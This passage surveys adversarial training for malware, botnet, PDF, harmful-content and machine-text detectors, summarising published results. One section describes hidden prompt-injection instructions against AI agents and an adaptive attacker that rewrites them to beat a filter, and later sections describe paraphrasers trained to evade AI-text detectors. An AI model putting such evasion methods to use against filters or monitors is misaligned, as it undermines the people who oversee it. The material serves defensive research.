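Researchers call the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) follows one network through FGSM training on CIFAR10. Around the 13th pass through the data, the network's accuracy against FGSM jumped on both training and test images, while its accuracy against ten steps of PGD collapsed. The FGSM results alone would have suggested that the network had become much more robust, even on held-out images, because those were attacked the same way as the training images.

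The remedy is to check the network with a stronger search than the one used in training. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), FGSM training with too large a step left networks with 0% accuracy under strong attack. The paper recommends running PGD on one batch of training data from time to time and stopping when accuracy on it suddenly drops. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) runs the check every 20 batches and switches to PGD training for a while if the network has begun to fail. These switches are rare enough to add little computation. Researchers agree less about the cause. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, attribute the failure to an imbalance between the inner and outer steps, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) continues work on the problem.

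Malware detectors can fail in a similar way. Al-Dujaili and colleagues described each Windows program by 22,761 yes-or-no features, one for each system function a program might call. Their attacks could add calls but not remove any, so that the malware would keep working. They wrote four versions of the inner step and trained a separate network with each. They then attacked every network with all four versions and with an earlier method by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues.

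One version of the attack changed a single feature at a time. The network trained with it missed 7.9% of malware under the same attack, slightly less than the 8.1% of unaltered malware that an ordinary network missed. But the training barely helped against two other versions, which follow the gradient in small steps and then round the result to yes or no. They got 99.5% of the malware past the trained network, compared with 99.7% past an ordinary one.

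The single-feature search had fooled the ordinary network only 41.7% of the time, which was a warning sign. A developer can run this comparison before training starts, and a search that often fails to fool an undefended detector is a poor choice for the inner step.

Small gradient steps with random rounding gave the best results. The network trained this way missed between 5.9% and 7.0% of malware under all four versions, and 35.0% under the method by Grosse and colleagues, which was not used in its training. Its training included about four times as many distinct malicious examples as the ordinary network's, whereas the single-feature search added almost none. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest using this count as a running measure of robustness. It is only a rough guide, since another version produced about three and a half times as many examples and its network still missed 39.6% of malware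 under one of the attacks. More recently, *REPLICANT* (2026) also links the breadth of protection to how many different attack paths are included in the detector's training.

### Three training schedules and their costs

The worst-case input changes as the detector changes, so a developer has to decide how often to search for it again. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three schedules. Continuous adversarial training generates new attacks throughout training. One-off retraining attacks the finished detector once, adds the resulting inputs to the original data and trains again. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with ordinary training and generates new attacks only in the last part.

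Continuous training takes a lot of computation because each step of PGD requires a forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary update. With seven steps, a round of training takes about eight times as much computation as usual, which agrees with the 8 to 10 times that Dyrmishi and colleagues cite. FGSM needs only one extra forward and backward pass, so researchers have worked hard to prevent it from collapsing.

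Which schedule takes the least computing time depends on the attack. Suppose that ordinary training takes 100 sweeps through the data, and that fine-tuning replaces the last 10 with adversarial ones. The middle column below gives the number of sweeps when a seven-step gradient attack is run on every training input. The last column gives the time needed to attack 10,000 files one after another with a very different attack, which modifies real malware files. That attack takes 45.3 seconds per file in the comparison by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

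| Schedule | Total sweeps with a fast gradient attack | Attack time with a slow attack on real files |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous training | 800 | 524 days |
| Fine-tuning | 170 | 52 days |
| One-off retraining | 307 | 5 days |

With a gradient attack, fine-tuning takes the least computing time. One-off retraining takes longer because it trains the detector twice, the second time on twice as much data. With the slow attack, one-off retraining is faster than fine-tuning and may be the only schedule a developer has time to run. PGD would process the same 10,000 files in about 20 seconds, but it changes only the numbers the detector takes as input, which may or may not prepare the detector for real attacks.

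One-off retraining is limited because the stored attacks were aimed at the old detector. This would do no harm in the worked example, where (0.6, 0.9) remains the worst case until one of the weights changes sign. But retraining a neural network may move its weak points. Lowd and Meek's spam experiment used one-off retraining, which worked well against the word lists used in training. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), adding stored, correctly labelled adversarial malware to the training data also reduced evasion on two data sets. However, many of the stored samples fool only the less robust classifiers, so a strong detector might learn less from them.

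Fine-tuning avoids stale examples, but in the version Dyrmishi and colleagues describe, the final phase uses only adversarial examples. If the attacker alters only malicious inputs, a developer who followed this literally would leave harmless inputs out of that phase, and the false alarms from the worked example would return.

### Early tests on malware and later retests

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, tested four defences for Android malware detectors against twelve attacks. Three of the defences did not train on attacks. Distillation trains a second network on the first network's probabilities instead of on hard labels, feature nullification switches off features at random, and an ensemble combines several networks. For the fourth, adversarial training, they used small gradient steps with fixed rounding,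 one of the versions from 2018. The table gives the percentage of malware that each detector missed under some of the attacks.

| Attack | No defence | Distillation | Feature nullification | Ensemble | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 12.0 | 85.6 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Gradient steps with fixed rounding | 100 | 100 | 13.7 | 100 | 7.8 |
| Adding features typical of harmless apps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.5 |
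| Disguises made by a neural network | 77.1 | 95.8 | 100 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Removing suspicious features | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Removing and adding in turn | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25.5 |

Podschwadt and Takabi concluded that only adversarial training provided significant robustness. It was the best of the four defences overall, but it was strongest against the attack used in training and much weaker against disguises made by a neural network, where the ensemble did better. It did nothing against the removal of suspicious features, a change that was not allowed in the training attacks. Podschwadt and Takabi had included that attack for completeness, since a malware author would have to find another way to do whatever the removed feature did.

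In the last row of the table, the attacker can both add and remove features, and so could succeed every time by only removing them. The figure of 25.5% must therefore reflect an ineffective search that alternates between adding and removing, not a strong detector. The sample is also small. The undefended rates match those for the smaller of the two data sets, which had 398 apps, so the test would have included about 50 malicious apps, each of which moves a percentage by about two points.

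Later work tested the same kind of training with better attacks. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, argue that earlier evaluations had used gradient attacks badly suited to yes-or-no features. Such attacks produce fractions, and rounding these to 0 or 1 removes much of the attack's effect. More careful rounding alone raised the success rate of one existing attack against an elaborate defence from 8.25% to 36.82%. They also designed a new attack for yes-or-no features, which rounds its working solution after every gradient step and keeps the smallest rounded change that evades the detector. It succeeded against that defence 94.56% of the time, while 15 earlier gradient attacks had each succeeded less than 16.55% of the time.

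They then applied the new attack to networks trained on 60% of a set of 23,196 Android apps. With at most ten features changed, it got past an ordinary network 94.75% of the time and a network trained with the random-rounding method of 2018 51.35% of the time. With no limit on changes, it got past the random-rounding network 99.45% of the time. Training on a mixture of attacks reduced the success rate to 23.32% with up to ten changes, but only to 96.62% with no limit. Adversarial training therefore did not prevent evasion, but it did make evasion require more changes. A typical successful attack had to change 4 features on the ordinary network, 10 on the random-rounding one and 30 on the one trained on a mixture.

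Even this gain is hard to measure exactly, because the comparison did not hold the false positive rate fixed. The rate was 3.13% for the ordinary network, 6.45% after training with random rounding and 9.61% after training on the mixture. Part of the apparent robustness may therefore come from flagging more inputs of every kind, as with the first update in the worked example.

The protection also depends heavily on the kind of attack. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), training on MalGuise, an attack that uses a tree search, gave no robustness to PGD, and training on PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise. Quadrupling the allowance for PGD during training did not reliably help either.

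## Choosing attacks that could happen in practice

PGD is fast because it works only on the numbers that a detector reads. It does not check whether any program, email or document could produce the new numbers, so a detector may train on inputs that it will never encounter in use.

### Feature space and problem space

A detector uses a feature extractor *φ* to turn a real object *z*, such as a program or text, into numbers *x = φ(z)*. A feature-space attack changes *x* directly, while a problem-space attack changes *z*, which in turn changes *x*. Feature-space attacks may not be possible in practice because *φ* is rarely invertible. An altered *x′* may not correspond to any real object, and even if it does, there may be no practical way to find that object.

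Features often depend on one another. A detector of botnet traffic (messages sent by networks of infected computers) may use the number of bytes, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection. If the traffic has 1,000 bytes across 10 connections, the number of bytes per connection must be 100. The PGD attack can raise the number of connections to 12 without changing the other two features, but no real traffic could have that combination of values.

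The size of a change can also be misleading. Limiting it makes sense for images because a slightly changed image looks the same to a person. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, point out that this reasoning doesn't hold for malware. An attacker can add many instructions that do nothing, which changes the file's feature values a lot without stopping the malware from working. Removing a single JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF barely changes the feature values but may disable the malware.

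Dyrmishi and colleagues, following earlier work by Fabio Pierazzi and others, give four conditions for a realistic attack:

- The attacker can actually make the change. Someone who has only a compiled program, for instance, cannot easily rewrite its source code.
- The object still does its job after the change, so malware still runs and a threat still reads as a threat.
- The result is plausible to a person who inspects it.
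- The change survives preprocessing, meaning any cleaning or conversion that happens before the detector reads the input.

DeepWordBug and TextFooler are two attacks on text classifiers. DeepWordBug changes characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", while TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. In one comparison, a spelling checker filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.31% of TextFooler's. Whether an attack is realistic also depends on the setting, since a misspelling that looks odd in a news story may pass unnoticed on social media.

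### Testing cheap attacks against realistic ones

Dyrmishi and colleagues then asked whether training on unrealistic attacks protects a detector from realistic ones. They compared three versions of each detector: one with no hardening, one hardened with an unrealistic attack that takes little compute, and one hardened with a realistic attack. They used the same number of training examples from each attack and tested all three versions against the realistic attack.

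For text, the low-computation attack was DeepWordBug and the realistic one was TextFooler. For botnets, the low-computation attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE. Both follow the gradient, but FENCE adjusts related features together to keep them consistent. For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which uses a genetic algorithm to edit program files and runs each result in a sandbox (an isolated test computer) to check that it still works.

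The table shows robust accuracy, the percentage of attacked inputs that the detector classified correctly. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the realistic attack's benefit that the cheap attack delivered:

$$\text{share} = \frac{R_{\text{cheap}} - R_{\text{none}}}{R_{\text{realistic}} - R_{\text{none}}}$$

| Dataset | No hardening | Cheap attack | Realistic attack | Share |
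|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 | 24% |
| News stories | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 | 12% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0.00 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.85 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.84 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 | 3% |

Training on attacks that take little compute was sufficient for botnet detection, helped partly with text and barely helped with malware. More training on these attacks did not close the gap. Training with DeepWordBug for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 still left it less effective than training with TextFooler. For malware, raising the number of low-compute examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not change robust accuracy, although 1,500 examples from the realistic attack had been enough to improve it.

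The text classifiers also faced PWWS, a realistic attack that none of them had trained on. Training on the low-compute attack worked better here, with a share of 36% to 56%. Training on TextFooler protected the classifiers from PWWS at least as well as from TextFooler, but both attacks replace words with synonyms, so the classifiers had to generalise only a little.

Two of these results need caution. Despite the seemingly perfect botnet figures, the Rbot detector was poor to begin with. Its AUROC on ordinary traffic was 0.635, not far above guessing. The malware detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees with no gradient for PGD to follow. The researchers ran PGD on a separate neural network, so the resulting examples were not aimed at the detector they were meant to harden.

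That mismatch cannot be the full explanation, because MoEvA2, a genetic search that needs no gradient, failed too. In this study, passing a validity check was neither necessary nor sufficient for examples to be useful in hardening. All of MoEvA2's examples satisfied the researchers' written rules for valid program features, yet training on them left robust accuracy at 75.75%, slightly below that of the unhardened detector. Training on PGD's botnet examples worked perfectly, although none of them satisfied the rules for valid traffic.

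### Direction and size of the change

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by where the attacks go. Let *δ* be the change that the cheap attack makes to an input and *δ\** the change that the realistic attack makes to the same input. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\cos(\delta, \delta^*) = \frac{\delta\cdot\delta^*}{\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert\delta^*\rVert}$$

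They also measured how far each attack moves an input, relative to the distance from that input *x* to the nearest example *xₙ* that the detector correctly places in the class the attacker is aiming for:

$$\text{relative size} = \frac{\lVert x' - x\rVert}{\lVert x_n - x\rVert}$$

| Dataset | Cosine similarity | Relative size, cheap | Relative size, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
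| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet: Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware row fits the explanation well. PGD made tiny changes to nearly all of the 24,222 features, whereas AIMED made large changes, many of them to the features that record which system functions a program imports. (The figure of 42.26 may owe a lot to a few extreme files. The standard deviations in the original table seem to be in the wrong rows, and one of them is 629.)

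The direction and size of the changes do not explain why low-compute attacks worked so much better for botnets than for text. The two text attacks match at least as closely as the botnet attacks, and for Neris and Virut the realistic changes were about four times as large as the low-compute ones. Two other observations help explain the difference. TextFooler's examples were more widely spread than DeepWordBug's, so some fell in regions that the low-compute attack never reached. In the botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the bytes sent from port 443, so a detector that stops relying on that feature is protected from both.

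This explanation was fitted to three tasks after the fact. It's still useful because, before training anything, a developer can measure direction, size and which features are changed.

### What realism costs

The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the fast, unrealistic ones. The difference hardly matters at the low end, where TextFooler needs 0.7 seconds per sentence and DeepWordBug 0.15. There is little reason to use DeepWordBug for a quarter of the protection. The largest gap was in malware detection, where the fast attacks are most tempting but helped least. MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example, almost as long as AIMED, but its results were like those of an unrealistic attack.

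An attack's running time does not include the work of building it. Standard software libraries include PGD, but a problem-space attack needs a developer who knows the file format. For malware, the developer also needs a sandbox, since a mistake could infect their own machines.

### AutoRobust: learning to attack within the rules

Editing a record of what a program does takes far less work than editing the program and running it again. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) edited such records to harden a machine-learning component of a widely known commercial antivirus. The component reads a sandbox report that lists what a program did in 13 categories, such as files written, registry keys read and system functions looked up.

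Their method, AutoRobust, begins with rules about what an attacker could change without breaking the malware. The attacker may add entries in every category and replace entries in every category except system functions, but may not remove anything. If a file gets a new name, the name changes everywhere in the report. Within these rules, an agent learns to attack by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries sequences of changes and favours those that earned a reward:

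1. The agent takes a malware report. At each step it chooses a type of change, a category and a way of writing the new entry. For one type of change, a separate tool picks out the entries that matter most to the detector's decision.
2. It earns a reward if the detector stops flagging the report. It gives up after a fixed number of changes, either 1,000 or 2,000. An average report has about 1,000 entries, so these are generous limits.
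3. The detector trains for one pass on a mixture of original and altered reports with their correct labels.
4. The agent and the detector repeat this cycle 15 times.
5. For the final test, a new agent learns from scratch to attack the finished detector, using programs that were not in the training data.

The old agent was unsuitable for the final test because its reports would resemble those the detector had just trained on. The table shows the attack success rate (%) in that test for two versions of the detector.

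| Version and limit on changes | No adversarial training | Gradient-based training | AutoRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless, 1,000 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Malware or harmless, 2,000 | 80.2 | 71.8 | 1.6 |
| Which malware family, 1,000 | 100 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Which malware family, 2,000 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.5 |

Attack success fell to about zero for both versions of the detector, from about 100% for the one that identifies malware families and from somewhat less for the one that separates malware from harmless programs. Gradient-based training barely reduced attack success. Accuracy on unaltered programs stayed at about 99% throughout, but the malware came from only three families, which makes the basic task easier than in real use.

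The tool that picks out influential entries also shows how the detector changed with training. Before training, the version that separates malware from harmless software relied heavily on files, whose names an attacker can alter freely. Afterwards, registry keys and system functions mattered more. In the version that identifies malware families, system functions became the most important category, and they are the only entries the rules do not let an attacker replace.

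Tsingenopoulos and colleagues attach a guarantee to the method. If the agent earns 1 for an evasion and 0 otherwise, its average reward is its success rate. They call a detector robust with probability *p* when the best possible agent has

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = 1 - p$$

This is close to a definition, and the difficulty is finding the "best possible" agent. Reinforcement learning does not ensure that it finds this agent, so a measured success rate of 0% shows only that one trained agent failed, not that *p* equals 1. The guarantee also covers only the permitted changes, which exclude rewriting the source code, and it would no longer hold if attackers gained new capabilities. The agent in the final test could make the same changes as the agent used in training, so the test involved a new attacker but not a held-out kind of attack.

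The researchers trained on edited reports rather than altered programs. Each program must run for 150 seconds to produce a report, and they estimate that a full training session on real files would take about seven years on their equipment. Editing the reports took 45 hours. They confirmed by hand on a few programs that real malware could behave as the edited reports described. AutoRobust is therefore a feature-space method whose realism depends on its rules. If the rules wrongly forbid something that attackers can do, the detector is not trained against it.

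### When feature-space training carries over

Years earlier, Tong and colleagues had shown that the right constraint can make feature-space training effective. They studied four detectors of malicious PDF files. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, classify a file by its structure, that is, by which chains of references between objects it contains. The other two were versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size.

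They trained each detector on feature-space attacks, which change the numbers the detector computes from a file rather than the file itself. They then tested it with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDF files and uses a sandbox to check that the result is still malicious. For comparison, they also retrained each detector on EvadeML's output. This protected every detector against EvadeML, while feature-space training protected only the detectors that read a file's content, not those that read its structure.

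The remedy was to find what Tong and colleagues call conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malware. Ordinary statistical methods did not identify these features, so they wrote an algorithm that did. Keeping the features fixed during the feature-space attack made training effective for the structure-based detectors too. A likely reason is that an unconstrained attack can remove the best evidence that a file is malicious. Training the detector to label the altered example "malicious" then teaches it to rely less on that evidence.

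The researchers then tested the hardened detectors against several other attacks on real files. The detectors trained on EvadeML were fragile, while those trained in feature space with conserved features were robust to all of the attacks, including ones that altered the conserved features. So a realistic attack can be too narrow to train on, because one search method produces only some of the files that an attacker could make.

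Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that adversarial training should use every change that is feasible in practice and no others. The PDF results support including all feasible changes more clearly than they support excluding infeasible ones, since the attacks that gave the broadest protection included many that matched no real file. Still, AutoRobust protects system functions from replacement much as Tong and colleagues protect conserved features, and both let the attack vary everything else.

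### How far the attack should reach

Training a detector on attacks that are too loosely constrained causes false alarms. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training in earlier work had raised the false positive rate to 85% for PDF malware and 67% for Android malware. If an attack can change malware without limit, some of the modified files become almost identical to harmless ones, and a detector that learns to flag them will also flag the harmless files.

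Chen and colleagues looked for a limit that matches what an attacker does. A PDF file is a tree of objects. In their data, there were up to 42 kinds of branch directly below the root, and they measured a change by counting how many of these branches differ. Adding harmless pages to a malicious file alters one branch, however many pages the attacker adds. A limit on the number of changed features would treat two equally easy edits very differently, because changing the pages branch can flip up to 1,195 of the detector's features, while changing the metadata branch can flip at most four.

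Chen and colleagues also replaced PGD's search, which can miss the worst input, with interval analysis. This method passes the whole range of permitted inputs through the network and calculates an upper limit on the loss. If the detector still flags the file at that limit, no attack within the range can succeed. The range includes many broken PDF files that an attacker could never use, but Chen and colleagues accept this as long as false alarms stay low.

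Their detector provably withstood every permitted change to 92.27% of malicious files, averaged across three such limits. Its false positive rate was 0.56%, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary network. On the 2,698 harmless test files, that is about 15 false alarms instead of 2. Wider limits raised the false positive rate, which reached 2.3% when the attacker could insert material into any 41 of the 42 branches.

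Attackers who ignore the limits could still evade the hardened detector, but only with more edits. An evolutionary attack needed up to 21 times as many as it did against ordinary detectors. A version adapted to the defence needed up to 3.7 times as many, which is the more useful figure for a developer who expects attackers to adapt.

### A test on hidden instructions

A comparison from August 2026 applies the same question to AI agents, which read web pages, emails and files on a user's behalf. An attacker can hide instructions in that text. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a detector that scores each sentence and removes those it flags before the agent reads the text. Its input for each sentence is an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers that represents the sentence and how it fits the user's request and the surrounding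 text.

The detector was hardened in two ways. In embedding-space training, a single FGSM step shifted the embedding of a malicious sentence, and the result may not correspond to any possible sentence. In paraphrase training, a language model rewrote the malicious instructions in seven styles before training started, without feedback from the detector. A weight *α* set how much the adversarial examples counted in training. For the test, another language model rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds, using the defended agent's responses to improve the instruction. Neither kind of training had included this attacker.

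The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack, and the success rate of the adaptive attack. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are collections of agent tasks, and AgentDyn is the harder of the two. An attack succeeds only if it achieves the attacker's goal, so a missed sentence that the agent ignores does not count.

| Training | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
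|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| Embedding space, *α* = 0.01 | 49.4 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
| Paraphrases, *α* = 0.01 | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| Embedding space, *α* = 0.05 | 44.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Paraphrases, *α* = 0.05 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The two methods gave similar results, though paraphrases usually preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness. The similarity supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that feature-space training can carry over to real text. They also suggest that other tools from adversarial machine learning may work here.

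With no detector, attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time on AgentDojo and 35.1% on AgentDyn, so the detector already provided most of the protection before adversarial training. The extra protection on AgentDyn came with a large loss of usefulness. At *α* = 0.05 the agent completed almost none of its tasks, and a filter that deletes nearly everything will stop attacks even if it hasn't learned to recognise them.

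It is fairer to compare the hardened detector with an unhardened one that uses a stricter threshold. Lowering the unhardened detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced attack success on AgentDyn to 6.9%, the same as with embedding-space training at *α* = 0.01. The agent then completed 18.3% of its tasks, compared with 24.7% for the hardened version, which suggests that hardening has a modest advantage. However, raising the threshold to 0.75 also reduced completed tasks, to 23.3%. A filter that removes fewer sentences should not make an agent less useful, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

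The comparison is also between two inexpensive substitutes for training on the six-round attacker. The paraphrases were real text, but nobody had optimised them to evade the detector. Training on the attacker itself might have protected the detector much better than either substitute, or it might have produced the kind of narrow robustness that EvadeML did.

### Breadth as a second choice

Once a developer has found a realistic kind of attack, the next decision is how many other kinds to include. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, argue that detectors tend to overfit to common attacks. Users who post hate speech can swap letters for look-alikes, replace words or rewrite whole sentences, and defences usually address only one of these levels. If *P(D, a)* is the performance of detector *D* under attack *a*, there are two separate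 quantities to improve:

$$\text{worst case} = \min_{a} P(D,a), \qquad \text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[P(D,a)\big]$$

Suppose one detector catches 90% of posts under each of three common attacks and 10% under a rare one, while another catches 65% under each of the four. The first has the higher average across the four attacks, 70% to 65%. But attackers can choose which attack to use, and once they discover the rare one and switch to it, the first detector catches only 10% of their posts. Training a detector on attacks in proportion to how often they occurred in the past makes this weakness more likely.

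Chai and colleagues respond partly by changing what happens when the detector is in use. A language model rewrites each incoming post *N* times while keeping its meaning, and the detector averages its scores for all *N* + 1 versions. An attacker has tuned one particular wording, and the rewrites dilute its effect at every level. If each score has variance *σ²* and its expected value lies on the correct side of the threshold by a margin *δ*, then

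$$P(\text{correct}) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

With *σ* = 0.3, *δ* = 0.2 and nine rewrites, the bound is 77.5%. But the formula needs the scores to be uncorrelated, and rewrites of one post by one model may well share the same error. If the correlation between scores is 0.5, the variance of the average falls only to about 0.05, not 0.009, and the bound drops below zero, so it gives no guarantee. The margin is also an assumption, because a detector that misjudges a post's meaning will misjudge most of the rewrites.

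The full system also combines several detectors, and trains both the detectors and the weights given to their scores on known attacks. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack when detecting hate speech, rumours and extremist content. Rewriting every post means running a language model for each decision, and a large platform may not accept the added computation.

### A rule for choosing

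The evidence supports trying the cheap attack first where realism is expensive, but only with a small realistic test set to judge it by. For AIMED, 100 altered files would take about 75 minutes. A developer can then proceed as follows:

1. If realistic attacks take only a few times as long as cheap ones, as with synonym attacks on text, train on the realistic ones.
2. Otherwise, run both attacks on the same inputs and compare the direction and size of the changes and the features they affect. A poor match, as with malware, is a warning.
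3. Train one version of the detector on a small batch of each, and set both thresholds to give the same false positive rate. Calculate the cheap attack's share of the benefit on realistic attacks that neither version trained on.
4. If the share is close to 1, generate cheap attacks in bulk.
5. If it is much lower, change the cheap attack before producing more of it. Hold the conserved features fixed, or edit the detector's input under rules like AutoRobust's, and measure the share again.
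6. If it stays near zero, spend the budget on realistic attacks, even if that means a few hundred examples instead of many thousands.

Dyrmishi and colleagues go further and say that if a small number of unrealistic examples brings no improvement, adding more never will. They tested only up to four times the original number, but saw no sign that a larger batch would have helped. Whichever attack works best, the developer should train on several kinds and keep at least one realistic kind for testing only, since a detector trained on EvadeML alone looked secure until it was tested against a different attack.

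## Training an attacker and a detector together

Stored attacks stop being useful once a detector has learned from them. AutoRobust avoided this by training its agent and the malware detector in turn, a method called alternating training or co-training. Researchers also use this method for detectors of machine-written text, where the attacker is often a language model that rewrites a passage until the detector classifies it as human-written.

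### How the loop works

One round of alternating training has four steps:

1. The attacker rewrites a batch of machine-written texts.
2. The detector scores the rewrites.
3. With the detector frozen, the developer updates the attacker so that it produces more rewrites like the ones the detector missed.
4. With the attacker frozen, the developer updates the detector on human texts, the original machine texts and the rewrites, all correctly labelled.

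The next round starts from the updated versions of both. (The attacker can even be the model that the detector is meant to monitor.)

PGD also attacks the current detector, but it starts from scratch on every input, while a trained attacker reuses what worked on earlier texts. A trained attacker also produces real sentences, whereas a small gradient step from a word's embedding rarely reaches the embedding of another word. However, the detector trains only on the kinds of rewriting that this one attacker has learned.

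A generative adversarial network, or GAN, uses a similar contest for a different purpose. A generator makes images, say, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The developer wants the generator, and training has fully succeeded when the discriminator can only guess. In alternating training the developer keeps the detector, so the same result would be a failure. It would also be one that no further training could repair, because every detector obeys

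$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} \;\le\; \text{TV}(P_{\text{rewritten}}, P_{\text{human}})$$

The total variation distance between rewritten and human texts is 0 when they have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions never overlap. If an attacker lowers it to 0.3, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 31% of the rewrites. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) describes a dispute over what this distance means in practice. One group of researchers concluded from it that machine-written text is difficult to detect, while another proved that reliable detection is possible unless the two distributions are identical.

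### Rewarding a paraphraser for evasion

RADAR was, as far as Hu and colleagues knew, the first system to train a detector of machine-written text against a paraphraser. It uses three language models: a target model, a paraphraser and a detector. The target model, which stays fixed, generates the machine-written text by continuing the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of 160,000 human-written web documents. The paraphraser rewrites these continuations. The detector is based on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that researchers often adapt into a classifier.

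The paraphraser's reward for each rewrite is the detector's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. Reinforcement learning trains the paraphraser to increase this reward, with a cap on the size of each update and a small bonus for varied output. The detector's loss adds up its errors on human texts, original machine texts and rewrites. Errors on originals and rewrites count half as much as errors on human texts, because there is one of each for every human text.

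Hu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of eight small open models and tested them on news, stories, reading-comprehension passages, and essays by non-native English speakers. The table gives the average AUROC. Log rank and entropy are statistics that need no training, and OpenAI's detector is a RoBERTa classifier trained without an attacker.

| Detector | No paraphrasing | RADAR's own paraphraser | GPT-3.5-Turbo as paraphraser |
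|---|---|---|---|
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo took no part in the training, so the last column is a test on a held-out attacker, and RADAR's lead there is large. In the middle column, RADAR surprisingly detects its own paraphraser's output more easily than unparaphrased text, so by the end of training the paraphraser was making text easier to detect. The detector had learned patterns specific to that paraphraser, and only part of what it learned helped against another attacker. On the non-native essays, its AUROC was 0.932 against its own paraphraser and 0.763 against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

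### Whether the attacker has to keep changing

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, tested whether updating the attacker matters. The attacker in their system, GREATER, uses a scoring network to estimate how much each token matters to the detector's decision. It replaces the most important tokens with words of the same part of speech until the detector's label changes, then restores any original word it did not need to replace.

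The scoring network has two losses. One measures how well it predicts the gradients of a surrogate, a separate model that the developer can inspect. The other is low when the real detector mislabels the edited text. The first loss carries 95% of the weight. The detector's own loss is its classification error on the original and edited texts. Each training step updates the attacker and then the detector, so the edits start easy and get harder.

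Li and colleagues trained the detector on 8,000 texts from SemEval, a public collection of human and machine writing. For comparison, they trained other detectors on a single fixed kind of attack, either character edits or paraphrases. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Trained on edits | Trained on paraphrases | RADAR | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and formatting edits | 34.7 | 4.6 | 32.3 | 18.8 | 8.9 |
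| Paraphrasing | 70.6 | 54.7 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Typos introduced during generation, then corrected | 60.1 | 61.6 | 59.7 | 41.5 | 1.1 |
| Synonym replacement (TextFooler) | 72.3 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 14.5 | 6.1 |
| GREATER's own attacker | 96.6 | 87.1 | 84.3 | 71.0 | 46.1 |

Detectors trained on a fixed attack resisted that attack well but hardly resisted most others. GREATER did worse than the edit-trained detector against edits but better than the paraphrase-trained detector against paraphrases. It also protected against a much wider range of attacks than either of them, even though its attacker only replaced words.

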